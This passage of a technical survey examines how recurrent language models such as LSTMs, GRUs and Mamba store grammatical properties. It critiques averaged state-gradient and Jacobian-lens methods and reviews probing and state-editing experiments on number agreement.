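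For the 2020 network, the five best-kept directions made up over 90 per cent of the sum at long delays. The chance level of relative memory is therefore between 0.125, if one direction dominates, and about 0.29, if all five are equally strong. Where the singular-plural curve is below 0.29, it may be no higher than the curve for an unrelated direction.

At a delay of 0, the chance level is at most √(1/(64s)), where s is the largest singular value's share of the sum. The average of 0.72 for noun properties is therefore above chance if s is more than 3 per cent. This is a mild condition, since s would be 1.6 per cent even if all 64 directions were equally strong. The average of 0.47 for verbs is certain to be above chance only if s is more than about 7 per cent.

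The adjective results look like chance. The cosines with the five best-kept directions were 0.34 for comparatives and 0.26 for superlatives, on either side of 0.28. Verwimp and colleagues were slightly surprised by the low scores, since a comparative can signal that *than* will follow. But the network had little to learn from, because both forms are rare in the training text, and *than* came right after only 18 per cent of comparatives and *of* after only 7 per cent of superlatives.

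A property's relative memory can also rise while its influence shrinks. Suppose the genitive's relative memory rises from 0.5 at a delay of 20 to 0.6 at a delay of 40, while the largest singular value falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The genitive's effect on the state then drops from 0.025 to 0.006. Something similar may explain why the cosine between number and the best-kept direction rose again after a delay of 16. Verwimp and colleagues noticed that this rise coincided with an increase in the largest singular value's share of the sum.

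### Fading and narrowing memory

An average word's influence on the cell state fell quickly over the next few words, but some remained after more than 40. As the delay grew, this influence became concentrated in fewer directions.

Some narrowing would occur in almost any recurrent network. The influence of one state on a later one is a product of matrices, one for each step, and repeated multiplication magnifies small differences between directions. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, gives the ratio between the largest singular value of such a product and the m-th largest, over long delays, as approximately

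σ₁ / σₘ ≈ exp((λ₁ − λₘ) τ)

where τ is the number of steps and each λ is the average logarithmic growth rate of one direction. If one direction keeps 90 per cent of its strength at each word and another keeps 80 per cent, the first is more than ten times as strong after 20 words, even if they started out equal. Engelken's formula describes a single sequence, whereas the Leuven matrices are averages over many, but the tendency should be similar.

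An LSTM with random weights shows how much narrowing happens without learning. In the Leuven experiments, its largest singular value decayed exponentially, while that value's share of the sum of all singular values rose slowly. In the trained LSTM, the largest singular value was larger and decayed more slowly, and its share was higher. Verwimp and colleagues inferred that training taught the network to remember important properties for longer and forget other information faster. The first conclusion follows from the curves, but the second need not, because strengthening one direction raises its share even if the others fade no faster than before. For example, if the largest singular value is 1 and the rest add up to 9, its share is 10 per cent, and raising it to 4 without changing the rest increases its share to 31 per cent.

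They also compared several architectures trained on the same text.

| Network | Test perplexity | Memory compared with the main LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 256 cells (main) | 103.8 | – |
| LSTM, 128 cells | 115.3 | Weaker and more selective |
| LSTM, 512 cells | 99.8 | Less selective at first, more selective at long delays |
| GRU, 256 units | 108.2 | Weaker than the cell state; becomes selective more slowly |
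| Simple recurrent network, 256 units | 648.3 | Largest singular value below 10⁻¹⁰ after 20 words |

A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, has a single state vector and uses the same gate to remove old content and add new content. An LSTM can do one without the other, and Verwimp and colleagues suggest that this flexibility makes its memory more selective. The simple recurrent network seems to remember almost nothing beyond 20 words, but it had hardly learned the task. Its three training runs ended with very different perplexities, the best of which was 648.3.

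The sizes of the singular values are not strictly comparable across architectures. The variance correction puts the embedding spaces on a common scale, but the states have no such correction. The components of an LSTM's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, while those of its cell state can grow much larger, so part of the difference between their singular values comes from scale. The rate of decay and the degree of selectivity are not affected by scale.

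The amount of training text mattered at least as much as the architecture. An LSTM with 512 cells trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia was considerably less selective than the same design trained on 2 million, and its selectivity stopped rising after a delay of about 10 words. The strong narrowing in the Penn Treebank networks may therefore result partly from the small training corpus. Verwimp and colleagues measured the 2020 noun properties only in the main LSTM, so it is unknown whether the order of genitive, common-proper and number would be the same with a larger corpus or another architecture.

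### Rare and frequent words

Verwimp and colleagues also averaged the state gradient over all occurrences of each word. At a delay of 0, the largest singular value was at least 3 for 99 per cent of words that appear fewer than 10 times in the training text, and below 1 for 75 per cent of words that appear at least 500 times. Words like *the*, *of* and *was* had the lowest values, and words like *earthquake*, *plaintiff* and *turnpike* had the highest.

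To measure how fast the influence fades, they fitted an exponential curve to each word's largest singular value:

σ₁ = a e^(−bτ)

The decay rate b was 0.66 for *the* and 0.11 for *congressional*. At these rates, the influence of *the* halves about every word, and that of *congressional* about every six words. Of the words appearing fewer than 10 times in training, 76 per cent had a rate of 0.2 or less, while very frequent words mostly had high rates.

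This fits the idea that words with much meaning stay relevant for longer, but averaging could produce a similar pattern by itself. A word that occurs fewer than 10 times in 900,000 training words will usually occur at most once in the validation text, which has only about 70,000 words. The average for *the* covers thousands of positions, so derivatives that vary between contexts largely cancel, which can't happen for a word that occurs only once.

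Suppose that every word's gradient is the sum of a fixed part of size 1 and an independent part of size 3 that changes with the context. The average over n occurrences then has a typical size of √(1 + 9/n), which is 3.2 for one occurrence and 1.0 for a thousand. The rare word's average is about three times as large even though the network treats both words alike. Averaging could also distort the decay rates, because if the fixed part fades faster than the variable part, the average for a frequent word will fall faster than the average for a rare one. One could check for these effects by taking the gradient for a single randomly chosen occurrence of *the*, repeating this many times, and comparing the results with those for rare words.

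Verwimp and colleagues present the frequency effect as confirmation of an earlier LSTM study, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018). That study trained language models on the Penn Treebank and on Wikipedia text, then tested them with parts of the preceding text missing. Predicting infrequent words required more than 200 words of context, while predicting frequent words required no more than about 50. However, this result concerns the frequency of the word the network has to predict, whereas Verwimp and colleagues' result concerns the frequency of a word it has already read.

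Another experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues is a closer match. They removed all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than 5 words before the predicted word. Perplexity rose by about 65 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when they removed the same number of words at random. Removing function words such as *the* and *of* raised it by about 15 per cent, roughly as much as removing random words. Beyond 20 words, only content words had a sizeable effect. The experiment does not average derivatives, so it is good independent evidence that content words matter for longer than function words, though it does not separate rare content words from common ones.

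### What Mamba's state loses

The reconstruction experiments by Hossain and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, because Mamba's state tends to lose rare words. The decoder omitted numerals at a higher rate than any other part of speech, and organisation names at a higher rate than any other kind of name. On 256-token passages of news text, it left out 35.8 per cent of the tokens in organisation names when working from the smallest model and 12.3 per cent when working from one about ten times larger.

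Determiners such as *the* had the lowest omission rate. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct determiner appeared about 16,000 times on average, compared with 30 times for each distinct noun and 14 for each distinct numeral. Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in training contributes to the omissions, but they note that their finding is an association.

The result for numerals cannot be confirmed with the Leuven networks, because the standard version of the Penn Treebank replaces every number with the symbol *N*. These LSTMs therefore receive *3* and *1987* as the same very common word.

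For other words, the two findings are compatible, because a word can change the state a lot without leaving enough detail to identify it. If the surrounding words narrow the choice to two equally likely determiners, the decoder needs one bit from the state to identify the right one, but it needs about ten bits if they leave a thousand equally likely numerals. The state could therefore contain several times as much information about the numeral as about the determiner, and the decoder would still get the numeral wrong more often.

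LSTMs show the same combination of lasting influence and lost detail. Khandelwal and colleagues found that shuffling all the words more than 50 positions back did not affect predictions, but replacing them with random text did. They concluded that the network represents the distant past as a rough topic. Evidence from much larger models is similar. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared a transformer with a purely recurrent model, each with a billion parameters and trained on the same data. The recurrent model was better at predicting content words that did not continue a repeated phrase, but consistently worse at predicting the last word of a five-word sequence that had already appeared in the text.

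Hossain and colleagues did not test an untrained Mamba model, so it is harder to say how much of Mamba's pattern comes from training. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows why this control matters. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token passages from a single internal vector. The decoder recovered 5.0 per cent of the tokens when the vector came from a transformer trained on next-token prediction, and 4.7 per cent when it came from an untrained one. These percentages do not apply directly to Mamba, because a transformer's single vector is a much tighter bottleneck than Mamba's whole state. But without the same control for Mamba, the high omission rate for numerals could reflect how hard they are to guess as much as any effect of training on the state.

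### The explanations offered for the rankings

Verwimp and colleagues explained the 2020 order in linguistic terms. A genitive must be followed by a noun phrase, so the genitive property matters immediately. Number matters for subject-verb agreement, which is usually settled within a few words, so its influence declines. The common-proper distinction is mainly about meaning and stays relevant for longer.

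The explanation for the common-proper result has the best support. Common-proper scored higher than number at every delay above 0 in both experiments, despite the changes in method. It is also plausible that a semantic distinction would last, since there is evidence that LSTMs keep a rough topic over long distances.

The explanation for number covers why its influence declines but not why it starts out lowest. Agreement should make number important immediately after the noun, when the verb may be the next word. In the 2018 results, number ranked first at a delay of 0, which would have fit this explanation better. The genitive's late rise does not fit its explanation either, because the following noun phrase has long since appeared by then.

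These explanations came after the results, and the 2018 paper gave equally sensible ones for a different ranking. It attributed the strong effect of pronouns to their importance for the form of the verb. In 2020, nouns and verbs ranked above pronouns, and the explanation was that they are the main pivots of a sentence. If both rankings are easy to explain, the explanations add little evidence that either ranking is correct.

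Word frequency could also explain this order. Genitives, like names, are probably rarer than the words they are compared with, so both properties may score well because the state differs strongly between rare and frequent words.

The difference between *eats* and *eat* had the lowest relative memory of the three verb properties. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that English word order could explain this, since a network must retain the subject's number until it reaches the verb but does not need the verb's form to predict the object. However, their linear classifier also did worst on this distinction, and a property that the embeddings represent poorly may score low even if it would be useful to the network.

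If the agreement explanation is right, a noun's number should keep its influence until the verb when the noun is the subject, and fade sooner when it is the object. In "the dogs near the old gate bark", the form of the verb five words later depends on the number of *dogs*, while in "she fed the dogs near the old gate", no later verb depends on it. The published averages cannot test this prediction. A test could average the state gradient separately over subjects and objects, and compare the singular-plural vector's effect just before and just after the verb. This would show whether the effect's decline follows the grammar or only the number of words.

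## What averaged derivatives miss in a nonlinear network

For each delay, the Leuven method averages the network's responses at thousands of positions into a single matrix. Verwimp and colleagues acknowledge that this is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function. The approximation can fail because a word's effect may reverse from one context to another, because singular and plural may be too far apart for a derivative to describe the change between them, or because the words after a noun affect what the network's state retains about it.

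### Effects that cancel

If a small step in a noun's embedding raises one component of the state by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average response is 0, even though the component changes in every context. If the step raises the component by 1 in three-quarters of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, half the size of the change in each context.

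The gates of an LSTM can produce such reversals. When an LSTM reads a noun, it adds i × g to each component of the cell state, where i is the input gate and g is the candidate content. Suppose a step along the number direction affects only the input gate, and the gate is at 0.5, where its slope is 0.25. The step then changes the component by 0.25 × g. If the preceding words have set g to 0.8, the component rises by 0.2, and if they have set it to −0.8, it falls by 0.2. Averaging the gradient over these two cases gives zero, even though number affects the cell state in both.

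Cancellation can also change how properties rank. A property whose effect has size 2 but reverses in half of all contexts averages to zero, so it scores below one whose effect is 0.1 everywhere. This could matter for number, which affects the verb only when the noun is the verb's subject. The state's response to number may therefore vary more between sentences than its response to the common-proper distinction. If it does, averaging will lower the score for number more. We can't tell from the published curves whether a lower score for number comes from this averaging or from the network forgetting number faster.

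### Steps too large for a derivative

Suppose the input to a tanh is 3 for a singular noun and −3 for its plural. The slope of tanh at 3 is 1 − tanh²(3), or about 0.01, so a linear estimate from this slope gives a change of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The output moves from 0.995 to −0.995, a change of 1.99, which is more than thirty times as large. A network that separates the two forms strongly can therefore have a tiny derivative at both of them.

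A derivative can also overestimate the change. Halfway between the two forms, at 0, the slope is 1, which predicts a change of 6. But Verwimp and colleagues compute derivatives only at the embeddings of words in the text, so for this distinction they sample only the two ends of the step.

Averaging the slope along the whole path from 3 to −3 gives 1.99/6, or 0.33, which predicts the change exactly. A simpler alternative is to add the full difference vector to a noun's embedding, rerun the network on the same sentence, and subtract the old state from the new one. This measures the response to a step of realistic size, although it still includes the effects of any confounds in the difference vector.

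### Later words change the direction

Suppose a plural noun differs from its singular by 1 in each of two components of the cell state. If the next word is *near*, the forget gates keep 0.9 of the first component and 0.1 of the second. If it is *who*, they keep 0.1 of the first and 0.9 of the second. The remaining difference is (0.9, 0.1) after *near* and (0.1, 0.9) after *who*. Both vectors have length 0.91, but their cosine similarity is only 0.22.

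The average of the two is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and makes an angle of 39 degrees with each of them. It understates how much the state keeps and describes neither sentence well. The understatement grows with the number of kinds of following word. If sixteen equally common kinds each preserved a different component in full, the average would be a quarter as long as the difference in any one sentence.

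Verwimp and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each delay, so their method allows number to occupy one direction after one word and another after three, but it does not account for differences between sentences at the same delay. If the curve for number falls, the forget gates may have removed the information, or different words may have moved it to different directions.

### Averaging effect sizes instead

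Averaging is defensible because the method is meant to describe the network's typical behaviour. The method also requires no labels, so it can reveal directions that nobody thought to test, whereas a probe finds only the property it was trained to detect. Its results matched the known answer on the synthetic language, where a symbol's influence fell once it was no longer needed.

The synthetic test was easy, however, because every symbol plays the same role in each cycle, so the network's response is unlikely to reverse. The match still depended on averaging only over positions with a new symbol, which suggests that averages over natural text may also need to group similar contexts.

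Another option is to measure the length of the response in each context and then average the lengths. Let G be the state gradient in one context and Ḡ the average over contexts. For a difference vector d, the mean squared length of the response is

mean |G d|² = |Ḡ d|² + mean |(G − Ḡ) d|²

The first term on the right is the consistent response, which the Leuven method measures, and the second is the part that varies between contexts. The eigenvectors of the average of GᵀG give the directions with the largest mean squared effect, so the method would still need no labels. The table compares the two approaches using ordinary average lengths.

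| Response to the same small step | Length of the average response | Average length of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every context | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed in a quarter of contexts | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reversed in half of contexts | 0 | 1 |
| The two forget-gate patterns above | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Averaging squared lengths would also remove the bias in favour of rare words. In the earlier example, where every word's gradient had a fixed part of size 1 and a variable part of size 3, the result would be √10, or about 3.2, for both rare and frequent words.

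But effect sizes can overstate usable memory. An LSTM applies the same output weights at every position, so it could hardly predict a verb form from a response that points in an unrelated direction each time, yet that response would still count in full toward the effect size. Reporting both numbers would show how strongly the state responds and how much of that response is consistent. Both come from derivatives, so neither solves the problem of large steps.

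### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, averaged derivatives returned as a method for studying transformers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives from an inner layer to the output. A transformer has a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. The model predicts the next token from the last version of this vector. For layer ℓ, the lens is the matrix

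J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is the residual stream. The average covers source tokens t, the same and all later tokens t′, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an inner vector by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed *halfway* and *done*, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

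Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the model's general disposition to say a word. A derivative from one prompt mixes that disposition with the particular use of the concept in that prompt, so they averaged derivatives across prompts to cancel out the context-specific effects.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result from Stein (1981) to explain why averaged local derivatives might describe a network globally. If a function's inputs follow a normal distribution, its average derivative equals the slope of the straight line that best fits it over that distribution. For tanh and inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, both are about 0.25, so the average derivative does account for large steps in this case.

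The result fails if the inputs are not normally distributed. If they are 3 and −3 with equal probability, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.33, but the average derivative is 0.01. A very clean distinction between singular and plural would produce two tight clusters like these. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the argument on similar grounds in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, noting that transformer vectors have heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

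### When averaging helps

Ostrow and colleagues explain the lens by splitting its response to a direction v into three factors:

|J v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a is the average length of the response over all contexts and delays. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over delays within a context. Context coherence, ρ_c, is the fraction of this remaining length that is left after averaging over contexts as well. The Leuven method has a separate matrix for each delay, so only magnitude and context coherence matter. For the two forget-gate patterns above, context coherence is 0.71/0.91, or 0.78.

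One test of the theory used an artificial prediction task with three hidden variables. In one version, each variable has two states, and a key in the preceding token determines whether the current token reports the true state or its opposite. The key reverses the report half the time for the first variable, 12.5 per cent of the time for the second, and never for the third. An ideal predictor uses every report of the first variable, but its response changes sign with the key, so the averaged derivative for that variable is zero.

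The lens ranked the three variables by how consistently the ideal predictor responded to them, as the theory predicts. The order was the same in small trained transformers, though the results were noisier. For the variable with random reversals, the transformers' responses cancelled much less than the ideal predictor's. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards representations that do not depend on context, which would make averaging safer than the worst case implies.

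Lag coherence matters for grammar because pooling the delays cancels a response that changes sign from one token to the next. Ostrow and colleagues therefore expect the lens to capture slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, better than syntax. They propose weighting the delays by a wave of a chosen frequency to bring out faster changes. The Leuven method avoids this cancellation by keeping the delays separate.

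In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) compared averaged derivatives with the exact derivative for the passage being read. They tested concepts that a model had to work out on the way to an answer, such as an intermediate result in arithmetic. The table gives the median rank of the correct concept, first with the averaged derivative and then with the exact one. Lower ranks are better.

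| Task | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| Multi-step facts | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Multilingual questions | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Typing errors | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |

Exact derivatives worked better than averaged ones for arithmetic in all three models, but worse for the other three tasks. They also gave token probabilities closer to the models' actual output, although the predicted final vectors had slightly lower cosine similarity with the real ones. Mackey and colleagues suspect that details of the particular passage add noise to the exact derivative. Arithmetic may depend on those details, because the next operation determines how the model uses an intermediate result.

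Averaging derivatives over many sentences partly suits number agreement. A plural subject takes a plural verb in almost any sentence, but whether a noun is the subject depends on the sentence. An averaged gradient can therefore support claims about what the network usually keeps, but a claim about a particular sentence requires the derivative for that sentence.

### Derivatives where no word exists

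Mackey and colleagues also identified a problem with both averaged and exact derivatives. The vectors that occur in a model fill only a small part of the available space, but a derivative also describes the effect of steps that leave that part. They proved that, under certain conditions, one can change a smooth function's averaged derivative almost arbitrarily while keeping the function smooth and its values on real inputs the same.

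To show that this can happen in practice, they added a small trained component to LLaMA-3.2 3B. In a sentence about fruit flies liking a banana, the lens then ranked *toaster* first and *banana* 83rd. The model's most probable continuation stayed the same, and its output probabilities hardly changed.

The main Leuven network's inputs are even sparser, since it receives only the embeddings in its table. Training constrains what the network does at those points, but does not directly constrain how it responds to a small step away from them. In the tanh example, subtracting 0.5 sin(πx/3) from tanh(x) leaves its values at 3 and −3 unchanged but raises the slope at both points from 0.01 to 0.53.

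Ordinary training probably does not produce such deliberate mismatches. When Mackey and colleagues removed the steps that lead away from real vectors, the lens became much worse at identifying concepts, so those steps seem to carry useful information in normal models. But the mismatches are possible, which is another reason to check a derivative against the effect of replacing one real word with another.

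### What Mamba's state reveals

Mamba has a residual stream, like a transformer, and a recurrent state that passes information from one token to the next. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted the Jacobian lens to both. For the recurrent state, they averaged derivatives of the final layer's output with respect to the state, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They then tested whether the lens ranked known intermediate concepts highly in six kinds of task.

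Adding the state's readout to that of the residual stream improved recovery on at least five of the six tasks in every Mamba model tested. In Mamba-2, the state alone did better than the residual stream on all six. On a scale from 0 to 1, its recovery score was 0.80 for arithmetic, compared with 0.46 for the residual stream, and 0.71 for typing errors, compared with 0.30. For poetry it was only 0.10, not far above the 0.05 it scored with the state's components scrambled.

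One prompt was a question about what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is. In one layer of Mamba-2, *Seattle* ranked first in the recurrent state's readout from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the end. This pattern did not hold for a question about the emerald birthstone, where *May* appeared late in the residual stream and never in the top 100 for the state, although the model answered correctly.

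Wang and Reid then edited the recurrent state along the same directions. In a naming task, the model had to name a member of a category, and the edit was meant to change its answer, for example from Canada to Brazil. An edit succeeded if the new name entered the five most probable next tokens. In a two-step task, the model had to use the new concept to answer a question.

"Difference Vectors for Grammatical Properties in Recurrent Language Models" compares two kinds of edit. Coordinate exchange swaps the state's coordinates along the old and new directions, while sign-guarded steering always pushes the state away from the old concept and towards the new one. The table shows the results for edits to the recurrent state alone.

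| Model | Naming, exchange | Naming, guarded | Two-step, exchange | Two-step, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 7% | 65% | 1 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.3% | 77% | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 1% | 91% | 1 of 90 | 16 of 90 |

Even without an edit, each model gave the requested two-step answer in 1 of 90 cases, so guarded steering had a clear effect on this task only in Mamba-3. When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, Mamba-3's successes fell from 16 to 0, and it usually produced the new concept instead of the answer. For example, when they changed an elephant to a snake, the model gave the requested answer, *tongue*, after the state edit alone, but *snake* after the combined edit.

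Exchange can push the state the wrong way. Suppose the Canada and Brazil directions are perpendicular and the state has coordinates of −0.3 and 0.1 along them. Exchange lowers the Brazil coordinate to −0.3, whereas guarded steering raises it to 0.4. The results therefore show that a failed edit is weak evidence that a network does not use a direction. Because the two methods also make edits of different sizes, the results do not show which works better at equal strength.

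Wang and Reid also measured how similar the exact derivatives in Mamba-2's residual stream are across passages. Treating each derivative matrix as one long vector, they found an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.033 in the first layer, 0.16 in the middle and 0.54 near the end. If the matrices were equally large, cancellation would shrink their average over many passages to about the square root of the similarity times their size, which is 18 per cent in the first layer and 73 per cent near the end. These figures do not cover the recurrent state or effects on later tokens, where cancellation could be weaker or stronger.

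### Storing position by magnitude

The calculations so far assume that the state encodes information along a direction, even if that direction changes with the context. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that do not. They trained GRUs to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. When the repetition starts, all the information the network has about the sequence is in a single state vector.

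They first tested whether each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace of the state. They ran a trained GRU on two sequences, replaced the part of one state that supposedly held the token at a given position with the same part of the other state, and checked whether the output changed only at that position. In a second version, they looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens.

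For the smallest networks, neither version worked, so they tried an edit based on magnitude. To replace the token at position j, they added a scaled difference between two learned token vectors:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

The scale s_j depends only on the position and can shrink exponentially along the sequence. The table gives the accuracy of each edit, in per cent, by the size of the GRU's state.

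| | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence, no edit | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled difference | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The GRUs with 48 and 64 components thus used the same directions for every position and marked the position by magnitude. Larger GRUs had linear subspaces, although the scaled edit worked on them too. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the scaling parameters so that the scale no longer shrank exponentially, accuracy in the 64-component GRU fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

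A code with two symbols shows why such a state can't be read along a fixed direction. Suppose *A* is (1, 0) and *B* is (0, 1), and the first symbol is multiplied by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence *ABA* becomes (1.01, 0.1). The larger component identifies the first symbol as *A*. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), which identifies the second as *B*, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which identifies the third as *A*. The vector subtracted at each step depends on the symbol just identified.

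The states for all eight possible sequences lie on one line. As the first component rises from 0 to 1.11, the second symbol is *B* for two sequences, *A* for the next two, then *B* for two and *A* for two. No single threshold can separate the *A*s from the *B*s, and the best one classifies six of the eight sequences correctly. Changing the second symbol from *A* to *B* always moves the state by exactly (−0.1, 0.1). A difference vector would capture this effect perfectly but would still be a poor way to read the symbol. Changing the first or third symbol moves the state along the same line, so the direction does not show which position changed.

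The small GRUs' task strongly favored using magnitude. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but a state with 64 components has at most 64 perpendicular directions. Grammatical number has only two values, and a network rarely has to store the number of several nouns at once. The main Leuven LSTM also has a larger cell state, with 256 components. The result therefore shows that a recurrent network can store information without a fixed direction for it, but gives little reason to expect this for the number of a single noun.

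Layered codes are more likely to appear in nested sentences. Csordás and colleagues note that such codes suit sequences that a network must recall in order or in reverse, and the verbs in nested sentences come in the reverse order of their subjects. In the earlier example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", suppose the network stores the number of both subjects along one direction, with singular as +1 and plural as −1, and gives the outer noun, *flights*, a tenth of the inner noun's weight. The state's value along that direction is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Its positive sign gives the singular needed for *was*, and removing the inner noun's contribution leaves −0.1, which gives the plural needed for *were*.

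With this code, the inner noun's number would be easy to read from a fixed direction, but a threshold could classify the outer noun's number correctly in at most three of the four combinations. Csordás and colleagues did not test language models or LSTMs, though they suspect that LSTMs could learn similar codes. To test for such a code, one could compare the difference vectors for the outer noun's number when the inner noun is singular and when it is plural. If the two vectors match but no single threshold separates singular from plural outer nouns across the combined states, the network may be storing number in layers.

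## Whether the network uses the number it stores

An LSTM can keep a noun's number in its state for several words without that number affecting the verb it predicts. Verwimp and colleagues assumed that a word with a strong influence on the state also matters for the prediction. Testing this assumption requires changing the number in the state without changing the sentence's words, then checking whether the predicted verb changes.

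### Storage without use

Each word's score is the dot product of the hidden state h with that word's output vector w, plus a constant. After softmax, the log odds of *were* against *was* are therefore

log [p(*were*) / p(*was*)] = (w_were − w_was) · h + constant

Suppose that w_were − w_was is (2, 0). If changing the subject from singular to plural moves the hidden state by (0, 3), the odds of *were* against *was* stay the same. A move of (0.5, 0) is one-sixth as large, yet it multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

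The cell state, which Verwimp and colleagues examined, is one step further from the prediction than the hidden state, because the output gate lies between the two. If one component of the cell state is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, the matching component of the hidden state is only ±0.02 with an output gate of 0.02, but ±0.92 with a gate of 0.95. Keeping the gate low until the verb is due could be useful, since grammatical number might disturb the prediction of the words in between. A forget gate can also erase the number before the verb arrives, or the network may use it for something else, such as a later choice between *it* and *they*.

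Relative memory can also be low for a property the network uses, because it measures the total effect of a difference vector on the state and treats all components alike. If number changed only one component slightly, relative memory would be low even if that component determined the verb form.

### Agreement in nonsense sentences

A recurrent network can carry information from the subject to the verb only through its state. If it reliably picks the right verb form several words after the subject, it must have stored the subject's number and used it, unless other words indicate the right form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose *bark* because dogs, unlike neighbourhoods, bark.

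Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues from sentences in which at least three words separate two words that agree in number. They replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A network passed if it gave the right form of the last word a higher probability than the wrong one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

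| | English | Italian | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 41 | 119 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original sentences | 81.0 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 74.1 | 85.5 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 58.2 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Always the more frequent form, nonsense | 42.5 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5 per cent on the original sentences and 88.4 per cent on the nonsense ones, about three points above the LSTMs on each.

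The English evidence is the weakest. Only two English constructions met the criteria, and in one of them the verb agrees with an earlier verb instead of a noun, as in the example above. The published averages imply that 25 of the 41 sentences tested agreement with a noun. On those 25, the English networks were 89.6 per cent accurate with the original sentences but 68.7 per cent accurate with the nonsense versions, so they seem to have relied partly on meaning.

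These LSTMs also learned from about 80 million words, roughly 90 times as many as the main Leuven network did. Among the 68 English LSTMs that Gulordava and colleagues trained with different settings, those with lower perplexity tended to handle agreement better (a correlation of −0.78). It is therefore an open question how well the Leuven network handles long-distance agreement.

### Repairing the state after the subject

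Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, looked for grammatical number inside one of these English LSTMs, which has two layers of 650 units. They trained probes to predict the number of the main verb from the network's vectors at each word. The probe for the second layer's cell state averaged 91 per cent accuracy on sentences where the network later predicted the right verb, and 65 per cent where it predicted the wrong one. The stored number and the network's prediction are therefore correlated, but this alone does not show that one depends on the other.

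Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe at each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at every other position. The sentences had five words between the subject and the verb, the third of which was a noun of the opposite number. Probes trained on these five words worked about equally well on one another's states, but probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. They inferred that the network represents number in one way around the subject and in a different, more stable way afterwards.

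Transfer between probes is an imperfect test of this. A probe's weights also depend on the covariance of the states, which can change as the network reads more words. A probe could therefore fail a few words later even if singular and plural states still differed in the same direction. Comparing the mean difference between singular and plural states at each position would show whether the direction itself had changed.

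In sentences that ended in an error, number was already harder to read at the subject, before the misleading noun had appeared. So this is where Giulianelli and colleagues edited the network. After it read the subject, they moved the cell state and the hidden state of both layers a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic regression probe with weights w, such a step has the form

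s′ = s + η (y − p) w

where s is the state, y is the correct label (0 or 1), p is the probe's estimate and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. The network then processed the rest of the sentence normally.

One test sentence began "An official estimate issued in 2003". The network then gave *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*. The edit at *estimate* roughly halved the probability of *suggest* and left that of *suggests* almost unchanged. Over the whole test set, editing raised accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences.

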